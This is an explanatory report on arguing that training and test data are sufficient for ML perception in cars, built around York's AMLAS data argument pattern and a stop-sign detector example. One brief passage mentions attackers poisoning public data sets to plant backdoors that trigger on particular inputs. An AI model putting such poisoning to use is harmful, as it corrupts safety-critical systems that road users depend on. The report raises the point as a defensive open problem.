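# Data sufficiency as a safety argument for machine-learning perception

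## What it means to claim that data are sufficient

A camera-based object detector is software that draws a box around each object it finds in a vehicle's camera images and gives it a label, such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign". Engineers usually build such detectors by machine learning. People add the correct boxes and labels to a collection of images, and a training algorithm adjusts a model, typically a neural network, until its outputs agree closely with those examples. If the detector's errors could contribute to a crash, its developers have to argue that it is safe enough to use, and part of that argument concerns the data. A *data sufficiency claim* is the claim that the data used to develop and test a model are good enough for the safety requirements the model has to meet.

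### Examples in place of a specification

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, follow an imaginary stop-sign detector through its development and derive three safety requirements for it. The detector must find any stop sign on the vehicle's planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. In each frame, the probability that it reports a stop sign where none exists must be below 1%. It must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning applies to real vehicles. The 80 metres depend on the vehicle's maximum speed and its braking on a bad road surface. The 95% depends on in how many frames the decision software needs a detection before the car can respond safely.

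These are ordinary written engineering requirements, but they lack a rule for separating images that contain a stop sign from images that do not. A high-definition frame is a string of more than six million numbers, and nobody can write down which strings show a stop sign. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) raises the same difficulty when it asks what the specification is for recognising a pedestrian. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) offers a partial specification, that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, which a developer can use to filter out some false detections. Most of the rest has to come from examples. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, says that the specification for each learning component "is a set of training examples".

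ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars, assumes that engineers have specified each component completely and can check every refinement against the specification. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification. A specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs and outputs, whereas a training set lists a finite number of them, with no guarantee that they represent the rest. Successful training doesn't count as verification either, because training makes the model fit those examples. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports other researchers' conclusion that if engineers cannot fully specify a perception system, they cannot fully verify it, and testing it remains incomplete.

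A claim that data are sufficient relies on an assumption about how the model responds to inputs between the training examples. The National Academies describe this assumption as a form of smoothness: an input between training examples should produce a response between theirs. They add that some learning algorithms have trouble satisfying this. The assumption is weakest where the nearest examples are far away, so a large part of any data sufficiency argument is an attempt to show that the data have no large gaps where an error could hurt someone.

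*An Analysis of ISO 26262* contains a partial solution. Engineers who cannot specify a pedestrian can still write detailed requirements for the data sets and then check the sets against them.

### Safety cases and the three data sets

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A *claim* is a statement that could turn out false, such as "the detector finds stop signs in 95% of frames". *Evidence* is whatever supports the claim, such as test results, records of how a team collected its images, or the report of an expert review. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a University of York method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning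 component, including a reusable pattern for the argument about data.

For a driving system, the stated environment is its *operational design domain*, or ODD: the conditions, such as roads, weather, light and speed, in which its designers intend it to work. The National Academies give the example of a system that operates only on freeways, in daytime and in good weather. A detector for that system needs no examples of foggy junctions at night. A detector for a robotaxi that runs through a British winter does. (The component that decides whether the vehicle is still inside its ODD is a special case. Its training data, the Academies advise, should "surround" the domain with examples from outside.)

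AMLAS requires three separate data sets.

| Data set | What the team uses it for | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| Development data | Building the model | The developers |
| Internal test data | Testing candidate models on examples kept out of their training | The developers |
| Verification data | Checking a model that the developers consider ready for release | People independent of the developers |

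The verification data are kept secret from developers because a developer who learns that the model fails on one particular foggy image can add that image to the training set and soon have a model that gets it right. Hawkins and colleagues point out that such a model may be no better on the whole class of failures to which the image belongs.

The word "validation" is confusing here because it has three meanings. To a machine-learning engineer, it means the development team's frequent evaluation of a model during training, done to tune the training. "Validation data" in this sense are part of AMLAS's development data. In software engineering, validation is an independent assessment of whether a system satisfies the needs of its intended users, as Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) explain in a footnote in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*. A safety assessor who reads that a detector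 "reached 97% on the validation data" may well take the figure for independent evidence, when it comes from images that the developers used for tuning. AMLAS also has an activity called data validation, which checks that the data sets meet their requirements.

### Four links between the road and the data

York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Sufficiency of training data* states the aim in a sentence: developers should train the algorithm on data that are "sufficiently representative" of the operating environment and the operating scenarios. That phrase covers several things that can go wrong separately. For a sufficiency claim to succeed, four links have to hold:

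1. The description of the ODD lists the conditions that matter to the detector.
2. The data requirements capture that description and the safety requirements.
3. The data meet the data requirements.
4. Data that meet the requirements are fit for the use that the team makes of them.

The ODD description comes first because everything else refers back to it. For their stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues list six *dimensions of variation*, which are operating conditions that can change and may affect the model: rain, fog, the angle of glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and how badly the sign is damaged. Each has a few levels, such as none, low, medium and high for rain. The list comes from an analysis of the operating domain and discussions with domain experts, and the safety case has to justify that it includes enough dimensions. It doesn't include snow, for example,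 so a team could write correct requirements for all six dimensions, collect data that meet them, and still have no picture of a stop sign with snow stuck to its face. Checking the data against the requirements would not reveal this gap. Ashmore and colleagues list measuring completeness over the whole operational domain as an open research challenge.

A *data requirement* is a stated property that a data set must have for the team to build or check a model that meets the safety requirements. Hawkins and colleagues give an example for a detector that must locate every pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their true position. If some labellers mark the middle of the body and others the nearest foot, the differences between labels can take up much of that 50-centimetre margin, however many images the team collects. The data requirement is therefore that labellers record the edge of the pedestrian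 closest to the roadway.

AMLAS sorts data requirements under four properties. Relevance is how well the data match the intended use, completeness is how well they cover the conditions of that use, accuracy is whether samples and labels are correct, and balance is how samples are distributed within the set. Balance and completeness are the easiest to confuse. In *Sufficiency of training data*, a guidance page from York, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson distinguish them by treating balance as a property of the data set itself and completeness as a property of the set in relation to the intended operating domain. For example, a set with equal numbers of every type of sign is balanced across sign types but may be incomplete because it shows none of them in the rain.

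Checking the data against the requirements is the most routine of the four links, since much of it is inspection and counting. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany, so the team has to find and remove signs that do not occur on British roads. There are also too few images with heavy rain, so the team reaches the required number by adding *synthetic data*, that is, samples from simulation, image editing or a generative model. Ashmore and colleagues also list as an open question whether artificial rain affects the detector in the same way as real rain.

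### Why fitness depends on the use

Development data are meant to produce a good model, and a data set that matches conditions on the road can be rather poor for this purpose. Learning algorithms usually minimise the average error over the whole training set, and the National Academies warn that they tend to achieve a low average by accepting more mistakes in uncommon situations. A developer who needs the detector to work in heavy rain therefore has good reason to include a far larger share of heavy rain than occurs on the road. The Academies go further and recommend engineering the training data scenario by scenario, with an accuracy target for each, and no longer assuming that training and test data come from one fixed distribution.

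A data set can greatly over-represent challenging situations. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo, the robotaxi company, assembled a public data set of 4,021 challenging driving segments. In a trial of the selection method on 6,391,012 miles of driving logs, automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then accepted about 30% of those miles, which left roughly 0.03% of the driving. A data set made up entirely of such material contains these situations at something like 3,000 times the rate at which the cars met them, though the exact factor depends on Waymo's criteria for what counts as challenging. The data set serves to train and compare models that plan a driving path, not detectors alone. Such data are useful for improving a model, but the failure rate on those segments does not measure the failure rate of a day's driving.

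Verification data may also be unbalanced if their purpose is to break the model. Hawkins and colleagues ask the people who collect them to adopt a different mindset from the developers' and look for realistic ways the model could fail in operation. The two York documents differ somewhat on what such data must cover. The 2021 guidance requires verification evidence to demonstrate coverage of the relevant dimensions of variation and their combinations. In the 2025 paper, Paterson and colleagues write that verification data must be accurate and relevant but need not be balanced or complete, and will tend to over-represent difficult but realistic cases. The lack of balance is easy to defend, since nobody expects a stress test to have the same mix of cases as ordinary traffic. It is harder to justify relaxing the coverage requirement, because nobody has tried to break the model under conditions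 that are missing from the verification data.

Estimating how often the detector will fail on the road is another job altogether. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, distinguish testing that assesses reliability from testing that hunts for faults. They define the quantity of interest, for a classifier, as the probability that it gets the next random input wrong. To compute it for a finite set of possible inputs, take 1 for each input that the classifier gets wrong and 0 for each that it gets right, multiply by the probability that this input comes next in operation, and add everything up. If one groups the inputs by condition, the sum becomes:

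F = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₙfₙ

F is the overall failure rate. Each p is the *exposure* of a condition, here the share of operating frames in which it occurs, and each f is the detector's failure rate within that condition. The conditions must not overlap, and together they must cover everything the vehicle encounters.

Suppose that 1% of frames contain dense fog, and that the detector fails on 20% of foggy frames and on 1% of all others. Then F = 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0119, or about 1.2%. A verification set in which half the frames are foggy would show a failure rate of 10.5%. This set serves its purpose of exposing the weakness in fog, but it overestimates the failure rate on the road by a factor of almost nine.

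The lopsided set can still be used to estimate the overall failure rate. If the team knows from another source that fog makes up 1% of operation, it can weight the two failure rates from the verification set by the true exposures and recover the 1.2%. The estimate requires *known exposure*, and a representative sample is one way to get it. Reweighting also requires the foggy frames in the set to resemble foggy frames on the road. If the team deliberately picked the worst fog it could find, it has inflated f itself, and weighting by exposure won't correct that.

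A safety engineer also wants more than a good value of F. The sum counts all failures alike, but misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is much worse than misreading it as 30, an example from Hawkins and colleagues. The National Academies therefore want much lower error rates in scenarios where the harm would be more severe, which requires knowing f for each condition.

This causes problems for rare conditions. Suppose a stop sign is half hidden by a fallen branch in 1 of every 10,000 frames. A team that collects 100,000 representative frames can expect about ten with the branch in them. If the detector fails on half of all such frames, the condition adds 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005 to F, or five thousandths of a percentage point, which is too little to notice. Ten frames are also too few to estimate f well. Even if they come from ten unrelated encounters, a detector that misses the sign 10% of the time,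 twice what the 95% requirement permits, would get all ten right about 35% of the time. The frames may also be related. The definition that Dong and colleagues use assumes that successive inputs are independent, but successive video frames are not. At ten frames per second, the rate of the Waymo recordings, all ten could come from one second beside one branch.

A data set can be large, representative and adequate for measuring F, and still contain almost nothing about a condition that matters. Collecting a thousand frames of the branch would take about ten million representative frames. Confidence bounds quantify the problem precisely, but this arithmetic is enough to explain why teams search for rare conditions instead of waiting for them to appear.

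### Three kinds of rare scenario

A *rare scenario* is a situation inside the ODD with very low exposure, whether or not anybody has thought of it. Low exposure is a fact about operation, and one cannot infer it from a data set. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), which introduces the KITScenes LongTail data set, classes night-time scenarios as long-tail data because 88% of scenarios are daytime recordings. That rule may be sensible for assembling a benchmark, but a car that operates around the clock drives in the dark every day, and a shortage of night images in its development data would be a gap in collection.

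Some rare scenarios are well known, such as Hawkins and colleagues' example of a young child who crosses in front of a fast-moving car. Any competent team would include this in its ODD description and could easily write a data requirement for it. The difficulty is in collecting data that meet the requirement, because nobody can record such events in quantity. AMLAS accepts that data sets will fall short for reasons like this and calls for a clear rationale where they do. Simulation is an obvious substitute, but it introduces what the National Academies call sim-to-real shift, a mismatch between the simulated training data and what the system encounters after deployment.

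Others are rare combinations of familiar conditions. The York guidance describes a car using its high beam in fog, on a rainy day, with ice on the road, while another vehicle approaches on the wrong side of the carriageway. Each condition belongs to the operating domain and may appear somewhere in the development data, but the combination probably does not. Multiplying the exposures of the individual conditions gives the exposure of the combination only if the conditions are independent. Ice and freezing fog share a cause, so they occur together more often than the product suggests. High beam and fog occur together less often, since drivers learn that the glare makes it harder to see. The guidance recommends that verification data concentrate on challenging conditions inside the operating domain, such as this combination. But each new dimension multiplies the number of combinations, and a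 requirement that names every condition may still not specify which combinations the data must contain.

Some types of situation have never been listed. The National Academies use the term *open worlds* for environments that produce them, where a system will encounter novel objects and vehicles even within its operating domain. For such a type, the chain breaks at its first link because the type appears in no ODD description. It also has no data requirement and no exposure to enter in the sum for F. Beforehand, engineers can hope to estimate at most the combined probability of all such types, called the *unseen mass*. The Academies want each learned component to have a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is unlike anything in training. Engineers can test a detector by holding back some known novelties, but the result is valid only if those resemble the novelties still to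 come, and the Academies say nobody can test that assumption before deployment. After the first encounter with a type, the team can name it, collect data for it and retrain.

### Sufficient data and a safe model

Even if the data are sufficient, the detector may not be safe. Hawkins and colleagues say that data alone cannot guarantee that a model satisfies its safety requirements. They ask only that the data requirements make it possible to develop a model that does. Training has a random element, so the same data yield many different models, and Paterson and colleagues describe choosing among candidate models that trade missed signs against false detections. A model can fit the noise in its examples instead of the pattern. It can also come to depend on a shortcut, like the system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as critical evidence for bears. Better data can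 break such a correlation, but somebody has to examine the trained model to find out whether it depends on a shortcut.

A gap in the data also does not always make the vehicle dangerous. AMLAS allows less strict requirements for a learned component when other, conventionally built components provide redundancy. For example, a stop-sign detector's weakness in fog matters less if the vehicle also has an accurate map of every stop sign.

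Hawkins and colleagues give a reason to argue about development data even after the finished model has passed an independent team's tests on verification data. Verification demonstrates that the requirements are met, they say, but assurance of the development process is important too, as it is for traditional software. How much this adds probably depends on the conditions. Independent test images of stop signs in clear daylight are easy to obtain in large numbers, so the test results can provide most of the evidence. For the half-hidden sign in freezing fog, verification data are scarce, and the case has to rely more on the claim that the developers had the right examples, which is also hardest to support in those conditions.

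## How the AMLAS pattern organises the data argument

AMLAS divides the assurance of a learned component into six stages, and data management is the third. In the first stage, scoping, a team describes the vehicle, its operating environment and the component's role, and identifies which of the vehicle's safety requirements the component must meet. In the second, it translates these into requirements that engineers can test a model against, such as a minimum detection score. After data management come training, independent verification, and deployment in the vehicle. Teams usually go through the stages more than once. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model that fails more often on images with bright sunlight during internal testing, so its developers may go back and collect more such images.

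Each stage of AMLAS ends with the team filling in an *argument pattern*, a reusable outline of a safety argument, for its own system. The completed patterns together make up the component's safety case. In the data stage, the team writes data requirements, produces the three data sets, checks them against the requirements and then completes the ML Data Argument Pattern.

### Where the pattern came from

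The pattern goes back to 2019, when York researchers published a first argument pattern for models that help to diagnose retinal disease. That year, Ashmore and colleagues proposed relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance as the four properties that data need if a safety case is to rely on them. In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (2020), Picardi, Paterson and colleagues combined the two into a general outline for building confidence in a data set, a trained model or any other product of development by listing the properties it should have and then showing which activities secured each of them. In one of their examples, pedestrians pushing bicycles have caused system failures in the past. The team therefore requires "sufficient samples" of such pedestrians in the training set, and its evidence is an exploratory analysis showing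 that they are not under-represented.

In the 2020 outline, a team argues directly that its data have the four properties. The team may write data requirements along the way, but it does not have to argue that they are the right ones. The 2021 guidance by Hawkins and colleagues adds this step, so the team claims separately that the requirements are good enough and that the data meet them. This is an improvement, because "complete" means very little until somebody has stated what the data should cover.

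The 2025 journal paper by Paterson and colleagues applies the same structure to the road-sign detector. Its figure labels G3.2, G3.3 and J3.1 from the guidance as G2.2, G2.3 and J2.2. This looks like a mistake, since the paper also uses G2.2 and G2.3 for two claims about the model's safety requirements. The numbers below are from the 2021 guidance.

### Reading the notation

AMLAS draws its patterns in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard graphical notation for safety arguments. Only a few of its symbols matter here:

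- A goal (G) is a claim.
- A strategy (S) explains how smaller claims support a larger one.
- A solution (Sn) is a piece of evidence, and the argument stops there.
- Context (C) is information that a reader needs in order to interpret a claim, such as which data sets it concerns.
- A justification (J) gives the reason for a choice made in the argument.

The first digit after the letter is the AMLAS stage, so G3.2 is a claim in the data stage. Curly brackets mark the blanks. AMLAS also gives each document and data set a letter of its own in square brackets. (The [S] that stands for validation results has nothing to do with the S of a strategy.)

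### The claims from top to bottom

The version of the guidance on York's website shows the whole pattern in one diagram, which Hawkins and colleagues build from the following elements.

| Element | Content | What supports or explains it |
|---|---|---|
| G3.1 | The data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient | G3.2 and G3.3 |
| S3.1 | Argue over the data requirements | Data requirements [L] |
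| G3.2 | The data requirements are sufficient to make a model that meets its safety requirements possible | Data requirements justification report [M] |
| G3.3 | The data satisfy the data requirements | G3.4 to G3.7, read with the data generation log [Q] |
| S3.2 | Argue over each type of data requirement | J3.1, the reason for using these types |
| G3.4 | The data meet the relevance requirements | Validation results [S] |
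| G3.5 | The data meet the completeness requirements | Validation results [S] |
| G3.6 | The data meet the accuracy requirements | Validation results [S] |
| G3.7 | The data meet the balance requirements | Validation results [S] |

G3.1 is the data sufficiency claim. Its context lists the development data [N], the internal test data [O] and the verification data [P], so the claim covers all three. Strategy S3.1 bases the argument for this claim on the data requirements. If the requirements are good enough (G3.2) and the data meet them (G3.3), the data are sufficient.

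G3.2 and G3.3 can fail independently. Suppose a car operates day and night, but its team requires only images taken in sunlight and under cloud. A data set with plenty of both satisfies G3.3, but G3.2 is false because the requirements omit images taken in the dark. If the team requires night images but collects none, G3.2 is true and G3.3 is false. An assessor needs to know which claim failed, because the team would fix G3.2 by rewriting the requirements and G3.3 by collecting more images.

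The data generation log is context for G3.3. It is a record of what the team decided when it collected, processed and added to the data. Hawkins and colleagues require it because many different data sets could meet the same requirements, so the requirements alone don't explain how the team arrived at this one. In one of their examples, a team records video from an experimental variant of the planned car and assumes that the two cars' different handling doesn't affect the images used to estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead. Once that assumption is in the log, an assessor can challenge it, perhaps by asking whether a stiffer suspension shakes the camera. The evidence that the data meet the requirements comes from the validation results, not the log, and those results have to address each type of requirement for each data set.

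### The four properties

One **relevance** requirement in AMLAS for an object detector's data is that every sample assume a sensor position representative of the one on the vehicle. This excludes aerial photographs of roads, even if they show many pedestrians. To check relevance, the team compares its samples with the real environment. For European roads, for example, it would check the samples for road furniture found in the countries where the car will drive. If some images come from a simulator, the team must identify where the simulator departs from reality and show that the differences are not material to safety.

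Ashmore and colleagues point out that adding adversarial images can make a training set more relevant, even though the car will hardly ever encounter such images. These are images altered so that a model misclassifies them although a person would not, and including them with the correct labels can reduce misclassification. The source of the data also matters, because an attacker who adds malicious samples to a public data set can make the trained model behave as the attacker chooses on particular inputs. Ashmore and colleagues list detecting such backdoors as an open problem.

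**Completeness** is the extent to which the data cover a set of measurable dimensions of the operating domain. In AMLAS's driving example, a vehicle operates at all hours in changing light, so the data must include samples from all times of day, in sunlight, under cloud, on rural roads with headlights and under urban street lighting. When validating the data, the team must search systematically for gaps in coverage. Some dimensions, such as light level, are continuous, so the team must divide them into bands before counting samples, and justify its choice of bands.

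AMLAS defines completeness more narrowly than Ashmore and colleagues do, although its definition grew from theirs. They distinguish between all the inputs the software could accept, those it should expect in operation, those it may receive when another part of the system has failed, and those an attacker might supply. For example, a fly on the camera lens belongs to normal operation, while a cracked lens is a system failure. They want completeness considered for each group. AMLAS ties completeness to the dimensions the team has listed. This makes it much easier to check, but images taken through a cracked lens enter the argument only if somebody included lens damage among the dimensions.

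The rule that labellers mark the edge of a pedestrian closest to the roadway is an **accuracy** requirement. Some cases need a decision about categories before anyone can label them consistently. Ashmore and colleagues, for example, ask whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. Hawkins and colleagues suggest three sources of evidence for accuracy: an analysis of how the team collected and labelled the data, expert checks of random subsets, and the use of diverse sources, so that a fault in one sensor doesn't affect every sample. Labelling procedure alone can change a measured error rate considerably. In a study by Krause and others, which Hawkins and colleagues cite, the same model made 30% fewer errors when three retinal specialists settled their disagreements by adjudication instead of majority vote.

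In its simplest form, **balance** means having the same number of samples for each class. AMLAS also covers balance across features. In its road-sign example, the team counts the samples at each level of occlusion (how much of the sign is hidden). The guidance also describes a model for detecting acute kidney failure that was trained on data in which 93.6% of the patients were male, although doctors would use it for both sexes.

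Rare classes are difficult to balance. A team can add variants of the rare images, leave out some of the common ones, or give the rare ones more weight in training. Ashmore and colleagues warn that weighting can be ineffective for deep networks that go through the training data many times. If an imbalance remains, AMLAS requires the team to record it and justify using the data anyway.

The pattern leaves room at J3.1 to explain why these four types of requirement are enough. They come from a survey of existing research, which is a respectable source but doesn't show that a data set with all four properties leads to a safe component. The age of the data, for instance, has no heading of its own, so a team worried that road layouts have changed since it recorded its images would have to address this under relevance. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that J3.1 is unsettled, listing how to justify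 the desired properties of data from a safety perspective as an open question.

### How the data argument supports the safety claim

The most important safety claim, G2.2, belongs to the second stage of AMLAS and states that the model satisfies its safety requirements. The verification stage supports this claim directly. In that stage, independent people test the model or, for some properties, prove mathematically that it behaves as required. The data sets appear beside G2.2 as context, and a small black square on the link marks an *assurance claim point*, where the reader needs more reason for confidence and the team attaches a separate argument to provide it. Here, that argument is the completed data pattern. A similar square connects the argument about training to the model.

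The data argument is therefore about how far to trust the case for G2.2. Even if it is weak, the model may still satisfy every requirement. But suppose the detector finds 97% of the stop signs in the verification images, and the data argument shows that the team took nearly all of those images in dry weather. The 97% figure is still correct, but it is little evidence of how the detector performs in rain. Picardi and colleagues put such confidence arguments in separate patterns and regard a case without them as unclear and incomplete. The separation also makes the main argument easier to follow, since it can run from hazards through requirements to test results without a digression on labelling.

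In the 2020 version, development data and test data each had its own claim point. The 2021 guidance has one data argument for the development, test and verification sets. Under G3.3, all the data used must satisfy the data requirements, which include balance and completeness, but Paterson and colleagues exempt verification data from both. If a single list of requirements applies to every set, a good verification set of difficult cases will make G3.3 false.

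The obvious solution is a separate list of requirements for each data set. The wording of the guidance allows this, because it describes completeness and accuracy requirements as requirements on the development data. Verification data also get further scrutiny in the fifth stage, where the verification pattern of Paterson and colleagues includes a claim, G5.9, that the test data are sufficient to verify the intent of each safety requirement in its operating context. A separate document has to justify that claim. A team that uses one list for all three data sets would be wise to explain in its validation results which requirements it has relaxed for verification, and why.

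### Five data requirements for a road-sign detector

For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues condense the safety requirements into a score called mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the detector misses signs, reports signs that aren't there or draws its boxes badly. The model must score at least 0.90 across all the listed levels of the six dimensions of variation. From this requirement they derive five data requirements and describe what a team might report about each.

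| Requirement | Property | What it asks of the data | What the team reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR1 | Relevance | Images represent those from the vehicle's own camera | The recording camera differs, but its performance is comparable and its resolution identical |
| DR2 | Relevance | All road signs shown occur on UK roads | The images come from Germany, so the team must remove those with irrelevant signs |
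| DR3 | Accuracy | Each box encloses the entire stop sign, including any hidden part | Labellers received training, and the team checked a random sample of boxes |
| DR4 | Balance | Every sign in the Highway Code has the same number of samples | The team merged scarce wildlife signs into one class and used fewer speed-limit signs |
| DR5 | Completeness | Samples represent each viable combination of the six conditions | Heavy rain was too scarce, so the team added synthetic images |

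The example shows an assessor how easily a sensible check can fail to test whether a sensible requirement has been met.

The answer to DR1 compares cameras. Germans drive on the right and the British on the left, so the signs that apply to a driver usually stand on opposite sides of the image in the two countries. A German photograph of a stop sign can still pass the camera comparison, and it passes DR2 because Britain has stop signs too. A broad reading of DR1 could exclude the photograph, but the reported check would not detect the difference in position. Whether this matters depends on how much the detector relies on a sign's position, and a team that hadn't considered the question would have no reason to test for it.

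The report on DR3 contains a smaller mismatch, since the requirement is about signs but the report describes training labellers to mark partially obscured vehicles individually. This is probably a drafting error, but an assessor would have to ask whether the labellers ever received instructions for partially obscured signs.

For DR4, the team has too few images of warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife, so it merges them into a single class, which it can then balance. The detector can no longer tell these signs apart. That may be acceptable, since a driver slows down for deer and cattle alike, but the justification has to come from an analysis of how the vehicle uses the information. The data also no longer satisfy the requirement as written, which specifies equal numbers for every sign in the Highway Code. It is unclear why a detector whose safety requirements concern stop signs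 should need as many images of every other sign. A requirement derived from those safety requirements would more likely specify many images of stop signs and of objects that resemble them.

### Combinations required, single conditions checked

DR5 has the most bearing on rare scenarios. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each in the example, and ambient light, obscuration and damage have three, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The word "viable" allows the team to strike some of them out, such as strong sun glare in dense fog, though Paterson and colleagues give no rule for deciding which. Even if half of them went, the requirement would cover more than 800 different conditions for a stop sign alone. (The 2021 guidance has a larger example, with 16,856 combinations.)

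In the check described, the team analyses the distribution of features. They record the conditions in each image in a grid and find that too few images show a high level of rain. This analysis considers each condition separately, and the conditions have only 21 levels in total. Four well-chosen images could contain all 21, since no condition has more than four levels, but covering all 1,728 combinations would take at least 1,728 images. A data set can therefore pass the check and still fall far short of the requirement.

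Suppose the team has 500 images taken in heavy rain, all by day, and 5,000 taken in the dark. The data contain no stop signs in heavy rain at night, even though both counts look adequate. If the team then decides that 500 is too few and uses software to add heavy rain to 1,500 daytime photographs, the heavy-rain count rises to 2,000, but there are still no images of heavy rain at night. Synthetic images can fill this gap only if the team knows which combination is missing and adds the rain to night-time photographs instead.

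Each row of the grid records all the conditions of one image. The team could therefore do a better check by counting the distinct rows and listing the combinations that never occur, but the example does not report such a count.

The synthetic images must also meet the relevance requirement, DR1, like any others. Hawkins and colleagues want the data generation log to include a description of the augmentation process and a justification that the simulated conditions reflect reality sufficiently. The road-sign example doesn't include this justification. The team adds the images for completeness, but its claim that they are relevant is unsupported, and the detector's performance in heavy rain would depend on them.

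### A pattern without a threshold

Paterson and colleagues call the number of heavy-rain images insufficient but don't say how many would be enough. Similarly, the earlier requirement for pedestrians with bicycles was for "sufficient" samples. The pattern doesn't contain a number either. G3.5 is the claim that the data meet the completeness requirements, but the team writes those requirements itself, so a team with two images of heavy rain could require at least one and G3.5 would be true.

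G3.2 is supposed to prevent this, because a requirement for one image could hardly be sufficient to make a safe model possible. But G3.2 rests entirely on the justification report. Hawkins and colleagues use "shall" for whatever AMLAS makes mandatory, which includes the report, but they say only that it "may involve" expert review and statistical analysis, so those methods are optional. A report in which three experienced engineers state that the requirements look adequate would comply with the wording.

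Expert opinion has some value here, because people who have driven test vehicles through several winters know that wet snow sticks to signs, which no statistical analysis of a data set without snow would reveal. But experts are probably much better at naming conditions than at judging how many images of each one a neural network needs. In the road-sign example, an assessor can check how the team derived the 80 metres and the 95% in the safety requirements, and can dispute the inputs. There is no comparable derivation from the required score of 0.90 to a number of images in heavy rain. The example also contains nothing to support G3.2. Everything the team reports about DR1 to DR5 is evidence that the data meet the requirements, or an attempt to make them do so.

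G3.2 is harder to support than it may seem because it states that the data requirements are sufficient to *ensure* that a satisfactory model is *possible*. Since many data sets could meet the same requirements, the claim should be read as saying that a competent team could use any of them to develop a model that meets its safety requirements. A finished model that has passed verification is poor support for this claim because it shows only that one data set worked. The data argument is also meant to give confidence beyond the test results, which it can't do if its central claim depends on them.

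The best defence of AMLAS is that a general pattern could not contain a useful threshold. Teams have applied the method to decision support for treating sepsis, wildfire alerts and emergency braking for pedestrians. Paterson and colleagues also list ISO/PAS 8800, an automotive specification on AI safety, among the guidance it has supported. A figure of 1,000 images per condition might be excessive for one of these systems and dangerously low for another. Even for a single detector, the right number depends on how severe a failure would be, how much the images differ from one another and whether another component can catch the error. If there were a universal number, teams might also collect exactly that many images without considering whether that was enough. Picardi and colleagues state explicitly that patterns provide templates for the types of claims in an argument and don't by themselves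 specify the evidence for a particular system.

Instead of setting a number, AMLAS requires the team to look systematically for areas that the data don't cover and to justify any discrepancy between the data and the requirements. Hawkins and colleagues apply this to JAAD, a public data set of pedestrians at road crossings. Its labels are extensive and its pedestrians appear in many poses, but it shows a limited range of crossing types. A team that uses JAAD may have to explain why these types are relevant to the roads where its car will drive. It could show that the planned routes have only these types, or restrict the operational design domain to exclude others. Either answer gives an assessor something definite to examine, which the number of images alone would not.

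This answers the complaint about the missing number well, but it only partly answers the complaint about G3.2. The team has to justify a discrepancy only when the data fall short of a requirement, so a weak requirement leaves nothing to justify. The team also searches for uncovered areas only along the dimensions it has already listed, so in the road-sign example the search couldn't reveal the absence of snow either. Protection against a low threshold or a missing dimension therefore depends on the quality of the justification report and on an assessor who is willing to reject a poor one.

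## Evidence that the data requirements name the right conditions

Claim G3.2 in the AMLAS pattern, that the data requirements are good enough, depends on a list of conditions that the team has to write before it counts any images. The team can support the list by explaining how it drew it up, asking other people to look for missing conditions, and checking for them with other methods.

### Taxonomies and guide words

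The team can start from an existing taxonomy of operating conditions for automated driving, such as the ones in BSI PAS 1883, a British specification, and ISO 34503, an international standard. Both group the conditions into scenery (such as junctions and road surfaces), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). The team decides for each entry whether the vehicle has to cope with it. For the stop-sign detector, the team would have had to decide about the missing snow, because snowfall is one of the entries.

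A general taxonomy describes roads and weather, not the weaknesses of a particular detector. It may list snowfall without mentioning that wet snow sticks to signs. To find such conditions, engineers analyse how perception could go wrong. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), experts apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of a process. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) suggest CV-HAZOP, a version for computer vision. Analysts model the vision process, use guide words to work out how something could disturb it, and then keep the disturbances that matter for the task and the operating domain. For a stop sign, "less" applied to the visible surface might suggest a branch, a sticker or snow.

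Analysts can also apply such methods to the data set itself. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip company Qualcomm, compares four of them. The stop-sign examples in the table are this report's own.

| Method | How it works | Stop-sign example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | Apply guide words to the data requirements or design | "No" images of signs at night | Relies on expert judgement |
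| Fault tree analysis | Work backwards from a hazard to its causes | The car runs a stop sign because the training data had few damaged signs | Somebody must already have named the hazard |
| Failure mode and effects analysis | Start from a fault in the data and trace its effects | Labellers skip half-hidden signs, so the detector learns to ignore them | Can miss interactions between faults |
| System-theoretic process analysis | Look for unsafe actions in the whole system, including the training process | A new camera changes the images, but nobody retrains the detector | Produces many scenarios that are hard to rank |

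Fault trees are better for connecting a known condition to harm than for discovering new conditions. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend HAZOP and system-theoretic analysis for early discovery, though both depend on what the participants can imagine.

### Hazards when nothing is broken

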